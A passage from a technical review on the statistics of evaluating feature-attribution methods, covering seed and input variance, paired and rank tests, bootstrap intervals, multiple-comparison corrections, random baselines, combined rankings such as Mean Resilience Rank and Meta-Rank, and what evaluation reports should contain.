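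Normalisation doesn't make models fully comparable. Edin and colleagues replaced tokens with the mask token on most models, but GPT-2 has none, so they used its end-of-text token. Its scores therefore reflect a different replacement value. The search for the highest score can also exploit a model's erratic responses to unfamiliar inputs. The upper limit would then be too high for any sensible attribution to reach, and all the model's normalised scores would look poor. This may partly explain why the best method scored 0.75 on a BERT model and only 0.44 on a RoBERTa model even after normalisation. Edin and colleagues suspect instead that RoBERTa fits the assumptions of the attribution methods less well, but say this needs further research.

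Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. Edin and colleagues' exact search tries every order, which is practical only for very short texts. An exact search could use fewer runs of the model, because each reading depends on which features have been removed and not on their order. Twelve features would then need only 4,096 runs. For longer texts they use beam search, which builds the order one feature at a time and keeps only the $B$ best partial orders at each step. This takes about $BN^2$ runs for $N$ features. Keeping five orders was enough on most datasets, but AG News needed 1,000. A 512-token text took about ten minutes on a data-centre GPU. With five orders, a photograph divided into 196 patches would need about 190,000 runs, and one divided into single pixels would need more than 12 billion.

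## Confidence intervals and significance tests

The claim that one attribution method scores better than another can apply to the one trained network in the experiment, to every network that the same training procedure could produce, or to the methods in general. An auditor explaining a deployed network needs only the first claim and can support it by testing more images. A developer who plans to retrain the network needs results from several training seeds. Someone recommending a method for general use needs results from many datasets and architectures, because those will vary among readers.

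*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) warns that most published results on BERT are based on a few publicly released copies, so the results may not hold for the procedure that produced those copies. *From Correlation to Causation* (Klein, El-Assady and Jäger, 2022) observes that researchers largely ignore confidence and significance when they evaluate explanations.

### The seed part and the input part

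Let $d_{si}$ be method A's score minus method B's on image $i$ and the model from seed $s$, with higher scores better. It has four components:

$$d_{si} = \delta + u_s + v_i + w_{si}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the average difference over all seeds and images, $u_s$ is a shift that one seed causes on every image, $v_i$ is a shift that one image causes on every model, and $w_{si}$ is specific to the combination. If the evaluator tests $S$ seeds on the same $n$ images and the components are independent, the mean difference has variance

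$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{S} + \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(v) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{S}\right).$$

The first term is the seed part and the second is the input part. Using more images shrinks only the input part. With a single trained model, the seed part equals $\mathrm{Var}(u)$, which the evaluator can't estimate from one seed. The seed part doesn't matter for a claim about that model alone.

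In an invented example, an evaluator tests methods A and B on one model with 2,000 images. The mean difference, A minus B, is 0.040 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, so the standard error is $0.2/\sqrt{2000} = 0.0045$ and the 95 per cent interval is 0.040 ± 0.009. This interval excludes zero, so method A clearly wins on this model. The evaluator then trains four more models with different seeds, and the mean differences for the five seeds are 0.04, −0.01, 0.03, 0.00 and 0.02. Their mean is 0.016 and their standard deviation is 0.021. With five seeds, the $t$ distribution puts the margin at 2.78 standard errors, so the interval runs from −0.010 to 0.042. It includes zero, so the results don't show a clear win for method A across models trained with this procedure.

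Both results are correct, because Method A scores better on the first model but another training run might reverse the order. Testing 200,000 images would narrow the first interval to about ±0.001 and leave the second almost unchanged. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the second interval would exclude zero only with at least nine seeds.

The five-seed interval treats the 2,000 images as fixed, because a shift $v_i$ that affects every model doesn't show up in the spread between seeds. Including the largest possible contribution from the images would widen the margin only from 0.026 to about 0.029 here.

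### Paired tests on the same inputs

Two attribution methods usually explain the same images, so the evaluator should test the differences image by image. The paired $t$-test divides the mean difference by its standard error, $s_d/\sqrt{n}$, where

$$s_d^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2r\,s_A s_B,$$

$s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores, and $r$ is the correlation between them. If both standard deviations are 0.3 and the correlation is 0.8, $s_d$ is 0.19. Ignoring the pairing would give 0.42, and the evaluator would need five times as many images for the same precision. The test assumes that the images are independent, which is not true of several X-rays from one patient. It also assumes that the mean difference is roughly normally distributed, which is usually safe with hundreds of images.

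The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive ones with those of the negative ones. Gevaert and colleagues used it to compare each method with a random map because they couldn't assume normal data. The test still assumes that the differences are symmetric around their centre, and when they aren't it can disagree with the $t$-test. Suppose method A beats B by 0.01 on 900 images and loses by 0.2 on the other 100. The mean difference is −0.011, so A is significantly worse by the $t$-test, but it is significantly better by the Wilcoxon test because the ranks of the 900 small wins add up to more than those of the 100 large losses.

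With many images, either test can detect a difference too small to matter. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) reports a Wilcoxon $p$-value of about $2 \times 10^{-17}$ for the gap between LIME and XRAI, with an effect size of only 0.039. A small $p$-value is evidence that the gap isn't zero, so readers also need the size of the gap and its confidence interval.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, use paired $t$-tests over images. CASE is a variant of Grad-CAM that removes the part of the gradient shared with classes the network often confuses with the target. Williamson and colleagues removed the top 5 per cent of pixels and measured how far the network's confidence fell, with larger drops counting as more faithful. They compared CASE with five related methods on four pretrained networks, which makes 20 tests. Five had $p$-values below 0.05:

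| Network | Compared with | CASE's mean drop | Other method's mean drop | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Ablation-CAM | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.0057 |
| ConvNeXt | LayerCAM | 0.205 | 0.169 | 0.0099 |
| VGG-19 | Grad-CAM++ | 0.132 | 0.102 | < 0.0001 |
| VGG-19 | LayerCAM | 0.132 | 0.154 | < 0.0001 |
| VGG-19 | Score-CAM | 0.132 | 0.147 | 0.0065 |

Williamson and colleagues write that all three methods beat CASE on VGG-19, but by their own figures Grad-CAM++ did worse than CASE.

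These $p$-values come from tests on one trained copy of each network, so they support claims about those copies. Retraining a DenseNet with five seeds produced the same ranking of methods each time, but that check measured class sensitivity (whether a method's map changes when it explains a different class), not the drop in confidence.

### The bootstrap over images and seeds

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The evaluator draws 2,000 images with replacement from a set of 2,000, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then recomputes the mean difference. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval.

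Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap extends this to seeds. The differences are arranged in a table with one row per image and one column per seed. Each repetition draws rows with replacement, separately draws columns with replacement, and averages the cells where the drawn rows and columns meet. Drawing individual cells would be a mistake, because all the cells in a column share the same shift $u_s$. In the invented example, it would treat five seeds and 2,000 images as 10,000 independent results and give about 0.016 ± 0.004, which would wrongly look like a clear win.

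To demonstrate the method, they trained 25 copies of BERT from different seeds and studied gender bias rather than attributions. They measured how strongly a model's treatment of 60 occupations correlates with the real proportions of men and women in those jobs. They then compared two remedies that train on text with swapped pronouns, one by continuing to train the existing copies and the other by training new ones from scratch. The table gives the difference in correlation between the remedies under three ways of resampling.

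| What the bootstrap resamples | Difference | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |
| Both | −0.064 | 0.132 |

Someone who resampled only the seeds would have claimed a significant improvement. The figures roughly fit the variance formula. Under a normal approximation, the $p$-values imply standard errors of 0.027 for seeds and 0.041 for occupations. These combine to 0.050, compared with a standard error of about 0.057 for both together.

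An evaluator can pair seeds as well as images. Across seeds, the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 in the original models and from 0.0 to 0.4 after further training. The ranges overlap, but each further-trained model started from one of the originals, so Sellam and colleagues could compare them seed by seed. They found an average reduction of 0.162 ($p = 0.001$). Two attribution methods applied to the same trained models are also paired by seed, but when two architectures are trained separately, the evaluator has to draw their seeds independently.

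The Multi-Bootstrap assumes many independently sampled seeds and images, and five seeds are too few. Its proof also requires the score to be an average over inputs, though Sellam and colleagues expect the method to work for many other measures. In the invented example, five seeds can be drawn with replacement in 3,125 equally likely ways, and the mean difference is negative in 61 of them. The bootstrap $p$-value over seeds is therefore 0.02, while the corresponding one-sided $t$-test gives 0.08. The $t$-test accounts for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from five values, but it assumes that the seed effects are roughly normal, and five values are too few to check this.

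### How much evidence seed variance demands

Sanchez, Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated how seed variance affects comparisons between medical-imaging models. Their study doesn't involve attributions, but the arithmetic is similar. They start from an earlier statistical model of how often a paper wrongly claims that one network beats another, and add a seed variance for each network:

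$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2r\,s_A s_B}{n} + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2.$$

In this formula, $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations of each network's score across seeds. Sanchez and colleagues set both to 0.01, a middling value among the 0.002 to 0.024 that they found in studies with repeated training. For segmentation, where a network outlines an organ or tumour, they used a standard deviation of 0.197 between images and a correlation of 0.67. Putting these values into the formula gives the smallest lead that keeps the probability of a false claim below 5 per cent:

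| Test images | Ignoring seed variance | Including seed variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.023 |

Sanchez and colleagues conclude from their simulations that a difference must exceed about 0.03 to support a confident claim, and that differences of about 0.01 are unreliable however large the test set. The formula gives a lead of 0.01 a 24 per cent chance of being false even with unlimited images.

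The estimates of seed variance come from small datasets and may be too high for large test sets. The comparison of two networks also assumes that their seed effects are independent, which is reasonable if the networks were trained separately. When two attribution methods are compared on the same network, the shared part of the seed's effect cancels. The evaluator should therefore estimate the seed variance of the difference directly, since it may be smaller or larger than the variance in the table.

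### Rank tests across datasets and networks

For a claim about methods in general, each dataset or network counts as one observation, regardless of the number of images tested. If one method beats another on all five datasets in a study, a two-sided sign test gives $p = 2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$. The test cannot reach the usual 5 per cent level with fewer than six datasets.

For more than two methods, evaluators often use the Friedman test, followed by the Nemenyi test to find which pairs differ. Under the Nemenyi test, two methods' average ranks over $N$ datasets or networks must differ by at least

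$$\mathrm{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where $k$ is the number of methods and $q$ is a constant that depends on $k$. Nishankar and colleagues compared 11 methods on eight networks, for which $q$ is 3.22 and the critical difference is 5.34 ranks. The largest possible gap is 10 ranks, so they could separate the best methods only from the worst. Separating methods whose average ranks differ by one would take about 228 networks.

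Rank tests suit faithfulness scores because they don't assume that scores from different networks share a scale, but they ignore how large the differences between scores are. They also assume that the datasets or networks are independent, and their results generalise only if those datasets or networks represent the cases where people will use the methods. Researchers usually pick networks that are popular or easy to download, and several may belong to the same family.

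*ICE* shows how poorly one dataset can represent a whole category, such as a language. GPT-2's attributions had a higher win rate in German than in French on datasets written in each language (52.4 per cent against 15.8), but a lower one on film-review sentences translated from English (34.1 per cent against 37.6).

### Correcting for many comparisons

If we test 20 pairs of equally good methods, on average one test will have a $p$-value below 0.05. Three corrections are common. Bonferroni divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method compares the smallest $p$-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first $p$-value above its threshold. Both limit the chance of making any false claim to 5 per cent, whether or not the tests are independent. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest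 $p$-value is at most $0.05k/20$, and treats the results with the $k$ smallest $p$-values as significant. If the tests are independent or positively related, this keeps the average share of false claims among the significant results to at most 5 per cent.

Williamson and colleagues report 20 $p$-values for CASE and don't mention correcting for multiple comparisons. Under Holm's method, only the two results below 0.0001 remain significant. These are CASE's win over Grad-CAM++ and its loss to LayerCAM, both on VGG-19. The third-smallest $p$-value is 0.0057, above Holm's threshold of 0.0028. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, all five results remain significant. Whether CASE's two wins on ConvNeXt are significant therefore depends on whether the reader wants to control the family-wise error rate, as Holm's method does, or the false discovery rate, as Benjamini–Hochberg does.

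Nishankar and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction for their five measures. For faithfulness estimate, this raised the Friedman test's p-value from 0.011 to 0.055, so the result was no longer significant.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into parts. Of more than 30 tests, two had uncorrected $p$-values below 0.05, about as many as chance alone would produce. The study applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction separately to the tests behind each claim, such as the eight tests of one configuration. This grouping matters because a $p$-value of 0.006 would be significant at the 0.05 level after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests, but not for 30. An evaluator who chooses the groups after seeing the results can therefore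 make the correction more lenient.

### Comparing attributions with random ones

A test also needs a sensible null hypothesis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper points out that attribution methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, and argues that researchers should test their findings against explicit alternatives. Klein and colleagues suggest a random explanation as one such alternative.

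*ICE* compares an attribution with 50 random token sets and reports its win rate, the percentage of those sets that it beats. In the main experiments, each set keeps 20 per cent of the tokens. For each text, *ICE* also computes a $p$-value, $(1 + m)/51$, where $m$ is the number of random sets that do at least as well as the attribution. It runs the test twice, once deleting the tokens outside the set and once replacing them.

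The study averages win rates over 500 texts and computes 95 per cent confidence intervals from 200 bootstrap resamples. When it tests many texts at once, it uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate to 10 per cent. It treats a win rate above 55 per cent as evidence of faithfulness.

For attention weights, switching between deletion and replacement moved the win rate across the 55 per cent line in 5 of 28 combinations of model and English dataset:

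| Model and dataset | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1, IMDB (film reviews) | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 (review sentences) | 62.2 | 53.9 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6 | 52.4 |
| LFM2, AG News (news topics) | 57.0 | 51.1 |

The first two changes are far too large to be sampling noise. The last, of 5.9 points, is less certain, because the published intervals for win rates between 15 and 90 per cent extend about 4 to 6 points either way. With new texts, it might shrink to almost nothing. A paired interval for the change, computed on the same texts, would be more informative than separate intervals for the two win rates.

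The same caution applies to the 18 of 56 English configurations that did worse than random under deletion. *ICE* gives a margin of 5.5 points for a win rate of 34.2 per cent. With that margin, the intervals for nine of the 18 would include chance, which is 50 per cent. The other nine look worse than random, including gradients for GPT-2 on e-SNLI, which had a win rate of 29.5 per cent.

Using only 50 random sets also limits what the test can detect on individual texts, because the smallest possible $p$-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. With 500 texts and a 10 per cent limit, Benjamini–Hochberg can't find any text significant unless at least 99 texts reach that minimum. The study's BERT experiments use 100 random sets, which lowers the requirement to 50 of 500 texts, or 10 per cent. There, the share of significant texts was zero in 17 of 20 combinations of dataset and attribution method, and at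 least 11.4 per cent in the other three. Many of the zeros may be due to this requirement, rather than to attributions being no better than random.

Comparison with random sets shows when a good score is easy to get. *ICE* makes this comparison for written chains of reasoning, where the evaluator removes sentences instead of tokens. Raw comprehensiveness and the comparison with random sentences led to different verdicts in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only the raw score was favourable. On review sentences, for example, one 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a comprehensiveness of 0.86 but a win rate of only 20 per cent, because removing random sentences usually did at least as much damage.

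However, beating random tokens is weak evidence that an attribution is faithful. A fixed list of sentiment words such as "gorgeous" and "dull", written without access to the model, would probably also beat random tokens on any competent sentiment classifier.

### An interval covers one setting

All these intervals describe what would happen with new images, seeds or datasets under the same evaluation setting. The setting also shifts the difference between two methods, but it does so by the same amount in every row and column of the bootstrap's table, so resampling can't reveal the shift. For example, the narrow intervals that Madsen and colleagues obtained for recursive ROAR apply only to their way of masking tokens.

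For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the win rate is 86.4 per cent under deletion, with a confidence interval of 82.1 to 90.7, and 42.6 per cent under replacement. Testing 50,000 texts instead of 500 would narrow the interval but would not reduce the gap between the two win rates. *ICE* also tested masking on GPT-2 with 100 review sentences. Attention's win rate was 59.8 per cent under deletion but 12.9 and 13.4 under two kinds of mask. *ICE* reports that masking produces degenerate outputs on models of this kind, which is a reason to exclude it. There is no similar reason to exclude deletion or replacement for Llama 3.2, so an evaluator has to report both results.

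## Combining results across settings, and what to report

An evaluator who has scores from several defensible settings can combine them into one ranking, show all of them, or report a single setting fixed in advance. Two published schemes combine them using only the order of the methods, because raw scores from different step sizes or networks aren't on the same scale.

### Mean Resilience Rank

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank (MRR) as a defence against evaluators who pick settings to favour a method. The evaluator lists the set $A$ of acceptable settings, ranks the $M$ methods under each one from 0 (best) to $M-1$ (worst), and averages:

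$$\mathrm{MRR}_m = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{R_m(a)}{M},$$

where $R_m(a)$ is the rank of method $m$ under setting $a$. These are the results for eighteen settings on each of four datasets, where lower is better:

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | PneumoniaMNIST | ImageNet | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 ± 0.14 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 ± 0.31 |
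| Saliency | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.41 ± 0.30 |

With three methods, the worst possible value is 0.67, not 1 as Wickstrøm and colleagues describe, because the ranks stop at $M-1$ and the formula divides by $M$. A method that always came second would score 0.33, and so would one that came first in half the settings and last in the other half. LRP leads KernelSHAP by 0.02, or about four places in total over 72 settings.

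The table also contains errors. The values in each column should add up to 1, but those for PneumoniaMNIST add up to 0.91. On FashionMNIST, LRP's entry is 0.33 ± 0.00, which would mean it came second under every setting, but it had the worst score of the three under the settings selected for saliency. The ± values are therefore unreliable, and a lead of 0.02 is too small to support a preference for LRP.

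### Meta-Rank

Duan and colleagues combined the rankings from their 26 test cases in a different way. For each pair of methods, Meta-Rank takes the share $P$ of cases in which method $p$ beats method $q$ and converts it to log-odds. It then looks for one score $\kappa$ per method such that

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

If $p$ wins 20 of the 26 cases and loses 6, its score should be higher by $\ln(20/6) = 1.20$. If each wins 13, their scores should be equal. Eight methods form 28 pairs, so there are 28 equations for eight scores, and usually no set of scores satisfies them all. Least squares is the standard compromise. If the scores must add up to zero, it gives each method the sum of its seven log-odds divided by eight. The published scores do add up to zero:

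| Attribution method | Meta-Rank score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Saliency | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

A gap of 0.25, like the one between the top two methods, corresponds to one method winning about 15 cases and losing 11. Two equally good methods would often differ by that much by chance.

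When one method wins all 26 cases against another, $P$ is 1 and the log-odds are infinite, so the equations have no solution. The largest finite value is $\ln 25 = 3.22$, for 25 wins and one loss. If Duan and colleagues used natural logarithms and least squares, a method that lost 25 cases to each of its seven rivals would score $-7 \times 3.22/8 = -2.82$. Deconvolution's score is lower than that, so it probably lost all 26 cases to at least one rival, and they must have replaced infinity with a finite number.

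The formula doesn't supply the finite number that stands in for infinity, and the choice can affect the rest of the leaderboard. A clean sweep has log-odds of 4.60 if treated as a win rate of 0.99, and 6.91 if treated as 0.999. Using the higher value adds 0.29 to a method's score for every rival it sweeps. Saliency, LRP and guided backpropagation are within 0.21 of one another, so if only one or two of them beat deconvolution in every case, this choice could determine their order. Adding half a win to each side of every pair would keep all the log-odds finite, but the evaluator would have to state that convention too.

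### What a combined ranking leaves out

Ranks don't show how large the gaps between methods are. On ImageNet, saliency led the runner-up by 19.58 under one setting and by 0.45 under another, but both schemes count these as equal wins.

A method's average rank also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose A beats B under three settings and loses under two, so A has the better average rank. The evaluator then adds method C, which comes just behind B every time:

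| Method | Ranks under the five settings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0.8 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 |

B now has the better average, although neither method's scores have changed. Someone who wanted B to win could add a slightly worse variant of B to the comparison. Meta-Rank has a related problem. Its zero point is only the average of the methods included, yet Duan and colleagues read positive scores as good performance and negative ones as poor. Adding a second method as weak as deconvolution would probably lift saliency, LRP and guided backpropagation above zero.

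The list of acceptable settings is another choice that can favour some methods. Two of Wickstrøm and colleagues' three replacements are noise, so noise accounts for twelve of the eighteen settings and blur for six. LRP wins with blur on MNIST, so adding more kinds of blur would help it there. Wickstrøm and colleagues accept that a badly chosen list could make manipulation easier. In Meta-Rank, methods that suit aerial photographs have an advantage because ten of the 26 cases use them, as Duan and colleagues trained more networks on that dataset than on the others.

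An average can also hide the result that matters to a particular reader. KernelSHAP has the best MRR on FashionMNIST, and LRP has the best on the other three datasets. Wickstrøm and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the ranking for each dataset as well. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) similarly proposes that leaderboards publish how much each model's stability scores vary across attribution methods, and penalise models with high variance. Stability here is how little an explanation changes when it should stay the same. The variance would be useful to readers, but the penalty seems unfair, since including one poor attribution method could make any model look fragile.

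### Showing every setting

In what psychologists call a multiverse analysis, researchers repeat an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. *IPMAN* (2026), on how to display such analyses, distinguishes two purposes: drawing a single conclusion from all the results together, and finding out which choices change the conclusion. It argues that the usual displays serve the second purpose badly.

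Wickstrøm and colleagues' box plots show each method's scores over all the settings, with similar averages and a wide spread. A reader can't tell from them which method leads under any one setting, because the scores of two methods with wide spreads might rise and fall together from one setting to the next.

Comparing two methods setting by setting is more informative. These are the five results that Wickstrøm and colleagues report for LRP and saliency on MNIST, where lower is better:

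| Settings | LRP | Saliency | LRP compared with saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 28 pixels per step | 25.19 | 20.23 | 25% higher |
| Selected for saliency | 51.41 | 41.57 | 24% higher |
| Selected for KernelSHAP | 12.07 | 9.72 | 24% higher |
| Blur, 28 pixels per step | 19.31 | 22.96 | 16% lower |
| Selected for LRP | 37.79 | 46.23 | 18% lower |

The results fall into two groups. Judging by the size of the scores, the settings selected for LRP use blur with half the common step size, and the other two selected settings use noise, one with a smaller step and one with a larger step. If so, the replacement value determines which method wins, and the step size hardly matters. An average rank would hide this pattern, and readers would not know which setting to think about.

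A table covering hundreds of settings is unreadable. A specification curve instead plots the difference between two methods' scores under every setting, sorted from smallest to largest, with marks underneath to identify the settings. An evaluator with less space can report only the smallest and largest differences. If method A leads even in its worst case, then whether it leads doesn't depend on which of the tested settings is used.

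### Fixing one setting in advance

The evaluator can instead choose one setting before seeing any scores and publish the choice, a practice known as preregistration. This prevents selection after the fact and requires no extra computation. But *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out that the conclusion still applies only to that one combination of choices. For example, an evaluator who preregisters noise would not discover that blur reverses the result.

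That limitation matters less when the purpose of the evaluation determines the setting. Suppose a bank's loan model receives incomplete applications, and the bank's software fills each missing field with the median of past applications. A test that replaces features with those medians measures how the model responds to inputs it will receive in use, so the ranking obtained with zeros is irrelevant. A husky classifier, by contrast, doesn't ordinarily receive images with pixels painted black or blurred, so its use gives no reason to prefer either replacement. An evaluator without such a reason should report results for several replacements.

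### What a report should contain

For readers to judge a claim that one attribution method is more faithful than another, the report must describe the test as well as the methods. The right-hand column below gives an invented example for two methods, A and B, on ImageNet photographs.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Replacement value | Each image's mean colour, and blur |
| Step and patch size | 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, removed one at a time until none remain |
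| Removal order and score | Most relevant first and least relevant first; average probability of the original class |
| Normalisation | None; attributions keep their signs |
| Data and sample size | 1,000 validation photographs, drawn at random from those classified correctly |
| Training seeds | Five networks trained with the same procedure |
| Difference and interval | A better by 0.05 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.08), resampling seeds and images |
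| Random control | Random maps with the same smoothness as A's and B's |
| Settings tried but not shown | Twelve; B led in three of them, all with noise; scores in a public file |

The control maps need to be about as smooth as the attribution maps, because compact regions can score better than scattered pixels even when both are random. Readers need the last row to tell whether the reported setting was the only one the evaluator tried or the best of eighteen.

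Existing guidance covers parts of this list. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposed a ten-item checklist in July 2026. Researchers who follow it state the model and output they explain, the unit of attribution (such as pixels or words), the reference input, any rescaling or removal of signs, and the random seeds of methods that sample. They also report a sanity check, such as whether the attribution changes when the model's weights are randomised, and at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric. Most of the items concern how the researcher computed the attribution. The checklist doesn't cover several training seeds, a random attribution or the settings that a researcher tried but left out. One of its example answers gives "insertion AUC = 0.74" without the test's step size, the number of images or an interval, so a reader couldn't compare that figure with another study's.

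In their review of metrics, Dembinsky and colleagues recommend using several complementary metrics, ideally with different but reasonable settings, and comparing the scores with those of naïve or random explanations. The comparison is useful because few metrics have a threshold for a good score. They found no consensus on how to combine metrics into one number. Proposals include weighted sums, harmonic means and scaling by the best attainable score.

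The Quantus software library shows warnings when a user sets up a metric, while they are still choosing its settings. For faithfulness correlation, it warns that the result is likely to be sensitive to the replacement value, the subset size and the number of random subsets. It also warns that normalising attributions or taking their absolute values may destroy information, and recommends that users validate their choices. Users can turn these warnings off, and readers of the finished paper do not see them.

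### How often papers comply

No one seems to have counted how many papers on faithfulness state their replacement value, step size and number of seeds. The closest evidence is Duan and colleagues' table of the datasets and networks used in 15 earlier studies of attribution methods. Five of the studies used one dataset and one network, and only three examined whether results were consistent. Duan and colleagues did not draw these studies at random. About half are the papers that introduced the methods they tested, published between 2014 and 2017, so current practice may be better.

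*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) analysed 312 papers that introduce explanation methods and counted how many properties of a good explanation each one tested. This count measures how broad an evaluation is, but a paper could test several properties and still use a single unexplained setting for each.

Audits of related practices found poor compliance. *NIPS* (2018), a review of papers on supervised learning, found that 91 per cent gave no random-guess baseline. None of the papers that reported significance tests or intervals explained exactly how these were computed. That review is old and covers machine learning in general. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found evidence of a human evaluation in only 0.7 per cent of papers on explainable AI. Human studies take far more work than reporting a step size, so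 compliance with a reporting checklist could be much higher.

### The cost in model calls

Running many settings requires many calls to the model, which Wickstrøm and colleagues name as the main drawback of their scheme. For an ImageNet photograph, steps of 112, 224 and 448 pixels take 448, 224 and 112 calls, or 784 in total. Repeating these with three replacements, each with rescaling on and off, takes 4,704 calls for each photograph and method. The same calculation gives 588 calls for an MNIST digit. For three methods and all the images in their study, the eighteen settings take about 5.8 million calls, compared with about 277,000 for the common settings alone.

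The evaluator can skip the repeats with rescaling if rescaling leaves the order of the pixels unchanged. If the replacement pixels are fixed, the evaluator can also read the results for larger steps off the series with steps of 112. When both conditions hold, three series of 448 calls, one for each replacement, cover every setting, which reduces the total from 4,704 calls to 1,344.

Adding seeds and removal orders soon cancels the saving. With 12 methods, 1,000 photographs, both removal orders and five trained networks, 1,344 calls become 161 million. Removing 196 patches one at a time instead of small groups of pixels would reduce this to 71 million, and also using 200 photographs instead of 1,000 would reduce it to 14 million. The smaller sample makes the estimate for each network less precise, but the evaluator can still test all five networks. These figures exclude training the networks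 and computing the attributions. The evaluator needs new attributions for each network but can reuse them for every setting.

Combining the results takes almost no computing time. Duan and colleagues report that Meta-Rank combines rankings of 64 methods in about 0.12 seconds, not counting the removal tests that produce the rankings. Published scores can therefore save other researchers most of the work, and Wickstrøm and colleagues propose an open database for them. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues compared 17 attribution methods on 20 metrics and released all 326,000 attribution maps and 378,000 scores. A reader who disagrees with their choice of metrics can drop some and recompute the ranking without running a model.
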